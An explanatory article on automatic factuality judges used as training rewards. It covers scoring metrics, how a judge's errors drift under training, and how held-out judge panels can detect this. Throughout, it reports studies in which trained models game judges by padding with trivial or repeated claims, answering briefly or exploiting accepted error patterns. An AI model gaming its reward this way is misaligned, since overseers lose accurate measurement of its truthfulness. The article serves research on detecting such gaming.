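# Checking factuality judges again after a model has been trained against them

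## Factuality judges and their use as training rewards

A factuality judge is an automatic system that scores how much of a text is true, or how much of it a body of evidence supports. Most of the texts come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write fluently whether or not they have the facts right. The judge is usually a language model too, with access to a search engine or an encyclopedia. Checking these texts by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 per short biography for human checking, so they built a judge to automate it and ran the judge on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

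Because a factuality judge's scores are cheap to produce, developers can also train a model to raise them. A scoring system used this way is called a reward model. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics do largely the same job, although the two research fields seldom cite each other. In work on factuality, developers often use the same judge for both evaluation and training.

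### Scoring a long answer

Most judges of long answers follow the same three steps. Suppose a model, asked about the mathematician Ada Lovelace, writes this:

Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815, the daughter of the poet Lord Byron. She studied at Cambridge, then translated an article on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine and added notes longer than the article itself. She died in 1852.

First, a language model splits the text into short claims that make sense on their own, replacing pronouns such as "she" with names. Next, the system looks up evidence for each claim in Wikipedia or through a web search. Finally, a language model checks each claim against its evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

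| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace was born in London. | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace was born in 1815. | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace was the daughter of Lord Byron. | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace studied at Cambridge. | Unsupported (she had private tutors) |
| Ada Lovelace translated an article on the Analytical Engine. | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace's notes were longer than the article. | Supported |
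| Ada Lovelace died in 1852. | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace died aged 40. | Unsupported (she was 36) |

Write T for the number of claims extracted and S for the number supported. Factual precision is S/T, here 6/8 or 0.75.

A model can reach perfect precision by writing almost nothing. The first sentence of the biography yields three claims, all supported, so on its own it would have a precision of 1. Many judges therefore add a measure of recall, min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number that counts as enough. Nobody has a list of every fact a biography ought to contain, so K is a convention. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models it compared, which was 26 for biographies.

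With K = 10, the Lovelace text has a recall of 0.6. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The one-sentence version scores 0.46 because its recall is only 0.3. A longer biography with twelve claims, nine of them supported, scores higher, at 0.82, even though it has three unsupported claims and the original had two. Once a response has K supported claims, greater length is no longer an advantage.

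The best-known judges differ mainly in what they count as a claim. FActScore splits the whole response into "atomic facts", checks them against Wikipedia and reports only precision. It excludes responses in which the model declines to answer. SAFE (2024) rewrites vague references, discards claims it considers irrelevant and checks the rest with Google Search. VeriScore also uses Google Search but extracts only verifiable claims, so it would skip the "dazzling mind". FActScore would probably count that phrase as a ninth claim and find no support for it, lowering precision to 0.67.

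VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so a low score can mean that claims are false or only that the evidence didn't settle them. When annotators labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues, using the search results that the judge would receive, they found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted, with inconclusive evidence for the rest.

### Grading a short answer

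When a question has a single right answer, the judge doesn't need to extract claims. It compares the response with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this scheme for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored" is incorrect despite the hedge, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

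SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This score gives some credit for abstaining. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and abstained on 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and abstained on 35%, yet their scores were close, at 38.4 and 35.0. The paper points out that a model scoring below 50% can exploit this formula by guessing whenever it is at least half sure. The paper's alternative gives one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and a penalty of p points for an error. With p = 9, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

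Even here the grader has to make judgment calls. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which keeps the three grades and revises the grader, lists cases where graders can differ: a correct answer with extra information, an approximately correct number, and a response that may or may not count as an attempt.

### Turning the score into a training signal

The training judge is the judge whose scores are used to train the model. It can produce these scores offline, before training changes the model, or online, while the model is changing.

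In offline training, developers sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and keep a better and a worse one as a preference pair. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pairs the responses with the highest and lowest factuality scores. For its offline baseline, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) samples ten responses per prompt and takes the pair with the widest gap in precision, provided the gap exceeds 0.1 and the two lengths differ by no more than about 10%. Without the length condition, the model could learn that shorter responses are better.

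Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on the pairs. For a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ to the same prompt, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls drift from the frozen copy, because with a smaller β the probabilities must move further to reduce the loss by the same amount.

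In online training, the model writes fresh responses throughout and the judge scores them as they arrive, so the judge has to be fast. Chen and colleagues had to cut VeriScore's time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds before they could use it this way. The two dominant algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and both limit how much a single update can change the model. PPO estimates the average by training a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward.

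Four Lovelace biographies might receive rewards of 0.67, 0.46, 0.82 and 0.45. Their mean is 0.60, so their advantages (each reward minus the mean) are +0.07, −0.14, +0.22 and −0.15, and the update pushes the model most strongly towards the third. The original form of GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, but the variant that Chen and colleagues use does not. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares five published methods, three of which train online with PPO or a form of GRPO. The other two train offline, one with DPO and one with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good-or-bad label on each response.

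Online training often includes a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In its simplest form the model maximizes

reward − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The log ratio, averaged over the trained model's own responses, is the KL divergence from the frozen copy. If the trained model gives a response ten times its original probability, the log ratio is 2.3, and with β = 0.05 the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.12. This keeps the model's text similar to what it wrote before training. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether a response is true. Only the judge assesses that, and a false claim that the judge accepts earns the same credit as a true one.

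### Validating a judge before training

Developers usually validate a judge by having people label a sample of claims or answers and comparing those labels with the judge's. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which can mislead when most of the sample has the same label.

Suppose people have labelled 100 claims, 90 as supported and 10 as unsupported. Judge A accepts all 100, so it agrees with the people on 90. Judge B accepts 85 of the supported claims and 5 of the unsupported ones, so it also agrees on 90. Cohen's kappa separates them by correcting for chance:

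κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is 0.90 for both judges. The expected agreement p_e is the agreement two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. For Judge A it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so kappa is 0. For Judge B it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The false-positive rate, the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts, is 100% for A and 50% for B.

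Judge B accepts 90 claims, which is the correct number, because its five wrong acceptances offset its five wrong rejections. Its estimate of factual precision is therefore exactly right, even though it accepts half of the unsupported claims.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compares a judge with two annotators on 70 pairs of a clinical claim and a quotation meant to support it, using three labels: fully supported, partially supported and neither. The judge and the first annotator agreed on 64 pairs (91.4%). Chance agreement would be 39.6%, so kappa is 0.86. The judge was stricter in all six disagreements. The researchers chose the pairs to balance the judge's verdicts, so this level of agreement does not carry over directly to the mix of claims in ordinary text.

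Recent studies report widely varying agreement between automatic graders and people, even for short answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.97 and 0.93 between its grader and two annotators on 400 responses, against 0.95 between the annotators. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels on 900 short answers and found that every automatic method's agreement with them was well below the 0.81 between two people. The two studies gave people different tasks. In the first, annotators compared each response with the reference answer, much as the grader did. In the second, they decided whether anything in the answer was untrue, and could consult outside sources. An automatic labeller that treats every detail missing from the reference as a hallucination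 will reject answers that are correct by the second standard but include extra details. A prompt that stated the right criterion improved agreement for most combinations of judge and answering model.

People often disagree more about longer texts, which limits what any comparison with human labels can prove. In SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgments of summaries, raters agreed 73% of the time. Gehrmann gave several language models the raters' instructions and asked whether each summary was attributable to its source article. The models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 75% agreement for a grader with web access. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, but it also means that the human labels were not reliable enough to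 evaluate the grader without a second review.

Factuality is even harder to judge in specialist subjects. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues compared two automated judges with human annotators on 958 scientific claims. Kappa with the annotators was 0.27 for VeriScore (69% raw agreement) and 0.05 for an open version of FActScore (61%). The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.30 (72%). VeriScore's modest lead may be overstated, since the annotators worked mainly from search snippets that VeriScore had retrieved. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims about the news reached an agreement of 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Most of their differences were about how strictly to apply the standard, such as how many states must be quoted to support a claim that "most states" hold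 some view.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. Min and colleagues tested several judges on biographies by three systems. One judge, which combined retrieval with two ways of scoring a claim, came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but scored PerplexityAI, which writes from search results, 9.9 points too low. A simpler version was almost exact on PerplexityAI but overrated ChatGPT by 17 points. Nobody had trained any of these systems against the judges. Min and colleagues left the question of how the distribution of a model's outputs affects a judge's accuracy to future work.

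In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that five factuality metrics often contradicted one another across 11 datasets, and they advise users to validate a metric by hand in their own domain. Researchers training models for factuality have often relied on older validation instead. In the pilot study for FLAME, Lin and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, and cited its strong correlation with human judgments. Those judgments were of biographies that InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI wrote before anyone had optimized a model against FActScore. This leaves open whether a judge still agrees with people on the outputs of a model trained to score well with that judge.

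## How training changes a judge's errors

A judge can reject true claims and accept false ones, so its score for factual precision depends on more than how truthful the model is. Let p be the true precision, the share of the model's claims that are really true. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and let FPR be its false-positive rate. Out of N claims, pN are true, and the judge accepts TPR × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are false, and it accepts FPR × (1 − p)N of those. Adding these and dividing by N gives

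measured precision = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose that p = 0.60, TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.20. The measured precision is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, very close to the truth. A developer then trains the model against this judge, and the score rises to 0.80. Several different changes could have produced that number:

| | True precision | TPR | FPR | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
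| After: the model is more truthful | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After: some of each | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| After: no more truthful | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| After: less truthful | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The proxy-reference gap is the judge's score minus a better measurement of the same outputs. If the better measurement recovers p exactly, the gap is 0.02 before training. After training, it is −0.06 in the first case and 0.20 in the case where the model is no more truthful than before.

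The FPR can rise even if the judge's verdict on every claim stays the same, because it is an average over different kinds of false claim. For example, a judge might accept 5% of false dates, which are easy to look up, but 80% of false job titles, because it counts any page that puts the person at the right institution as sufficient evidence. If job titles make up a fifth of the model's false claims and dates the rest, the FPR is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20. Training rewards the model for false job titles far more often than for false dates. If job titles come to make up four fifths of its false claims, the FPR rises to 0.65.

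### Random and systematic errors

The identity can also be written as FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). If both rates stay fixed and TPR is larger, the score rises only when p does. With the rates above, raising p by 10 points raises the score by 7, so the score understates the improvement. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index, to analyse GRPO with a judge that has fixed error rates. In their model, training converges on correct answers whenever the index is positive, and the judge's errors only slow it down. When they flipped rewards at random while training a model to write Python, accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. They note that in practice the rates may drift during training.

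In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with long decimals, using an exact checker into which they had built errors. Random errors have a constant false positive rate (FPR) because they don't depend on what the model writes, but a model can learn to trigger systematic errors, which do. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, its FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, and accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with the checker that had no added errors.

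The same researchers then halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct value. This checker started with a lower FPR, but training against it produced worse models, apparently because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Wrong rejections did less damage than wrong acceptances. A checker that rejected every answer in English started with a TPR near zero, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and went on to improve at arithmetic. The researchers could track the FPR at every step because the errors were artificial and the task had exact answers. Tracking a factuality judge's FPR this way requires new reference labels.

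### Judge errors and definition gaps

So far the judge has been giving wrong verdicts. A score can also mislead when every verdict is right, because the metric counts things nobody wanted. This is a definition gap. The Lovelace biography had six supported claims out of eight, a precision of 0.75, and there are many ways to raise that:

| Type | Invented example | Precision | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
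| Judge error | The judge finds a page about Babbage at Cambridge and accepts that Lovelace studied there | 7/8 = 0.88 | One |
| Off-topic claims | The model adds eight true claims about Babbage's family | 14/16 = 0.88 | None |
| Trivial claims | It adds four claims such as "Ada Lovelace was a person" | 10/12 = 0.83 | None |
| Repeated claims | It says three more times, in new words, that Byron was her father | 9/11 = 0.82 | None |
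| Very short answer | It stops after the first sentence | 3/3 = 1.00 | None |
| Abstentions left out | Asked about six famous people (average precision 0.90) and four obscure ones (0.40), it declines the obscure four | Average rises from 0.70 to 0.90 | None |

If people labelled the claims again, they would find only the judge error. In the other rows, their labels would all match the judge's, so kappa would be 1. The true precision p has risen there, but the answers are no more useful. To find a definition gap, someone has to check whether whole responses answer the question, how many distinct facts they contain and how often the model declines.

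Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how far padding can raise FActScore. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write biographies full of trivial claims or full of repetition. Its ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, the trivial ones 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% with trivial claims. It scored only 35.4% with repetition, perhaps because a model has to get at least one fact right before it can repeat it.

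Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before the judge checks them. It discards claims that follow from statements true of almost anyone and never keeps two claims if one implies the other. With this filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the trivial ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. The experiment shows that padding works, but not that a model would discover it, since the researchers had used examples to teach the models to pad.

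Chen and colleagues did see definition gaps emerge in training. Rewarded for factuality alone, their model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore has three terms:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

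S and T are the numbers of supported and total claims, as before. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model prefers the response over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights. Including B discourages irrelevant answers, but it also adds a second judge, which can make its own errors.

Padding can also cause judge errors. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that score a summary against its source. Adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" to the end of a summary raised its score on four of the metrics by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. Such a phrase on its own scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. In one hand-picked example, the score for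 a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

These empty phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini when it was prompted to act as a judge. But it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source, an error that a developer testing only for empty phrases would have missed. When the researchers altered source documents to contradict well-known facts, it preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% with unaltered documents.

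### Why accuracy before training predicts little

Validation before training measures a judge's average accuracy on text that nobody has optimized against it. An error that is rare in this text hardly affects the average. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a kind of false statement that the judge always accepts. These errors lower the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a random sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no example. Online training with 256 responses per step would produce such a response about once every four steps and reward the false statement each time.

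Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. They conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. In one study they cite, a judge working without reference answers had a false positive rate of 32% on answers from weak models and 83% on answers from stronger ones. The study compared different models and did not train them against the judge. For judges that have a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi describe a shift in errors during training as a hypothesis. They recommend measuring both the false positive and false negative rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

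A more accurate judge can also be easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based checkers of mathematical answers with language-model judges. The language-model judges were more accurate on fixed test sets, but models trained against them were more likely to exploit their errors, which inflated the training reward.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which error a model would exploit. They reasoned that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure. Multiplied by the number of responses per step, it gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses:

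rewarded responses per step = responses per step × rate of production × FPR for that pattern

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts half the time is rewarded about 5.1 times, so training should favor it despite its lower false positive rate.

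To test this, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A language-model judge provided the only reward, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. They tracked 14 known patterns of worthless answer that some judges accept. Before this training, the model almost never produced them (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data containing each pattern at a chosen rate.

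In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model came to exploit at least one pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest FPR in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers seeded just two patterns, chosen so that one had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher FPR or the higher production rate. In all six, the model first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

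Higher overall accuracy did not protect the judge from exploitation. The researchers compared an open model used as a judge with a version fine-tuned for judging. The fine-tuned version was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the model trained against it exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the original.

FPR was still informative. The researchers also measured how often each metric ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored only slightly higher (0.974) than FPR alone (0.937), so its advantage was mostly in identifying the first pattern to take over. Exposure doesn't predict what happens after that. In several runs, a pattern with a higher FPR later displaced the first.

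The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts gains most when the honest attempts in its group fail. The equivalent for factuality would be questions about obscure subjects, which Lyu and colleagues did not test. Their evidence comes from one small model, one subject and patterns that they planted and knew how to detect. Nobody has a complete list of the false claims a factuality judge might accept. But models make plausible false claims without anyone planting them. In the example at the start of this section, 8% of all claims are false and accepted by the judge before training begins.

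A judge's persistent errors do not always grow during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on programming tasks using the original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs passed. A second group trained on the same tasks with about a hundred other tests each. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. After 400 steps, however, the main model's two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs had not grown. That share was flat in a second model family and fell in a third.

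Zhang had also sampled 16 programs per task before training and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted where the wrong rewards would fall, with a rank correlation of 0.80. An audit of the starting model's outputs can therefore be useful, at least for small models and short training runs, but it can't establish that the errors will stay where they were.

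### Earlier findings on reward-model accuracy

Researchers noticed in 2024 that a more accurate judge does not always train a better model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Their factuality reward models ranged in accuracy from 64% to 77%, and those in the middle of the range produced the best results. The researchers suggest that the most accurate ones led to overfitting. But they measured the results with another reward model, which was only 77.8% accurate, and collected no human ratings. The moderately accurate judges may have produced more truthful models, or models that this evaluator overrated.

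*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a different explanation. In its experiments, the variance of a reward model's scores across the starting model's responses correlated strongly with improvement in training, while accuracy alone sometimes did not. A judge can rank responses correctly but give them such similar scores that the model has little to learn from. The paper also used a reward model as its ground truth. Accuracy still matters in broad terms. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse than before training, and judges with at least 92% improved it.

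Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that reward models tend to overrate claims about subjects they don't know. A reward model that judges from memory has to guess about such claims, and its guess depends on the unfamiliar examples in its training data. The researchers trained one on responses from GPT-3.5 rather than from the model it would be used to train. Such data can include correct statements that the reward model can't verify, so it learns to give high scores to things it doesn't know. On unfamiliar subjects, it greatly overestimated the reward.

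They then built a "conservative" reward model from Llama 2 7B, using responses that Llama 2 7B had itself written. The writer and the judge now had the same gaps in their knowledge. Where the judge was ignorant, the writer had mostly been wrong, so the judge learned to give unfamiliar content low scores. The share of true facts in the trained models' answers rose:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
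|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Film and book plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The models trained with the two reward models stated similar numbers of true facts. The one trained with the conservative reward model did better because it stated far fewer false facts, and it gave vaguer answers about unfamiliar subjects.

Kang and colleagues used reward models that judged from memory because FActScore was too slow and expensive to run during online training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has since used a faster version of VeriScore to search for evidence during training, which reduces the need to guess. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, however, FActScore both labelled the reward models' training data and produced the final results, so any false claims it habitually accepts would have earned credit both times.

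## Checking with judges from other model families

Researchers can avoid grading a model with the same judge used to train it by scoring it again with a held-out judge, one that played no part in training. They usually choose a language model from another developer, hoping it will make different mistakes. Many use a panel of several such judges so that the result depends less on any one of them.

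### Comparing gains

The check has five steps:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts that the model did not see in training, and fix the list before looking at any results.
2. Generate responses from the model as it was before training (the base model) and from the trained model, using the same settings.
3. Score both sets of responses with the training judge.
4. Score both sets with the panel, without revealing which model wrote which response.
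5. Compare the training judge's gain with the panel's gain.

The last step compares gains because some judges are stricter than others. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, had three judges score the same responses by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 91.4% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.9% and GPT-4o 82.0%. Such differences exist before training, so they mostly cancel when each judge's earlier score is subtracted from its later one:

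growth in gap = (proxy after − proxy before) − (reference after − reference before)

Suppose the training judge's score rises from 0.62 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.50 to 0.55. The final scores differ by 0.25, but 0.12 of that difference was there at the start, so the proxy-reference gap has grown by 0.13.

A small shortfall in the panel's gain doesn't prove that anything went wrong, because a noisier judge has a smaller TPR − FPR and so shows a smaller gain from the same improvement. If true precision rises by 20 points, a judge with the earlier TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.20 shows a gain of 14 points, but one with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 shows a gain of 10.

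### A weak and a strong training judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check throughout training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions in medicine and science. Each prompt came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge considered met. In a sample of the rubrics, about half the weight went to criteria that require a specific factual statement. The training judge was therefore partly a factuality judge, but it checked whether the answer contained the listed facts, not whether every claim in the answer was true.

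The researchers compared two training judges from OpenAI, the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini and the more capable GPT-OSS-120B. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training iterations, the panel scored the model's answers to 300 test prompts in each subject, using the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge.

To find out what the model was learning at each stage, they looked at newly credited criteria, those that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

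exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject 20 of them, the rate is 0.5.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria credited against the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
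|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The fourth column gives shares of all criteria, not only of those the panel rejected, so its figures are lower than false-positive rates would be.

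With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising almost to the end. The panel's score for medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and was 0.36 at step 450. In science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. By the panel's standard, some of the early gain was real, but the later increases in reward were not. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the reward and the panel's score rose together. The problem also occurred in larger models. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini judging models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

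HealthBench, a separate benchmark that scores medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, gave similar results. The model trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. However, the grader was GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, so this check was not fully independent of the training judges.

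The researchers also examined 53,447 criteria that a training judge had credited and the whole panel had rejected. The errors fell into three groups of similar size: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer had not stated, or accepted a related but different statement. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges.

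It is less clear how far to trust the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' labels with those of medical and scientific experts, using macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on "met" and "not met" labels. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80 in both subjects. By this measure it was as good as the panel, so when they disagreed, the panel was not necessarily right. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained models. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

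### A check without a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the same researchers devised a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the trained model's own instructions and sample ten responses per prompt. They then compute the probability that the model assigns to each response with the rubric and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average of

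log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with it

where a token is a word or part of a word. If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

In the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The researchers could therefore have used it to decide when to stop training against GPT-4o-mini, which they could not have done with the reward. But it doesn't identify which claims are false. It also requires a written list of criteria for each prompt, and a reward based on factual precision has no such list.

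### Judging with and without the rubric

Because the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, it could detect judge errors but not definition gaps. To look for those, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three models compare medical answers from the base model and the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel favored the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel favored the base model on 78.4%. Ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

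| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 3.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether the answer was correct. The model learned to include more, and its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of them (−0.01). A judge that measured only factual precision could therefore miss the increase in false claims.

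The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers worded the instructions. They told judges working without the rubric to score a long answer with several errors lower than a short, accurate one, which favors the base model's shorter answers. On HealthBench, whose criteria put more weight on avoiding errors, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here.

### Do different judges make different errors?

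Language models often overrate their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that their judges scored their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs. Better writing could explain some of that gap, but *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own responses. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found this family preference even when judges apply a rubric.

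Judges' preference for models from their own family is a reason to avoid judges related to the trained model. This preference has a limited effect on a comparison of gains, though, because the base and trained models belong to the same family and both benefit. Errors that the panel shares with the training judge distort the comparison more, because training can make those errors more common.

Unfortunately, models from different developers share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture,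 shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used some models to grade others, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

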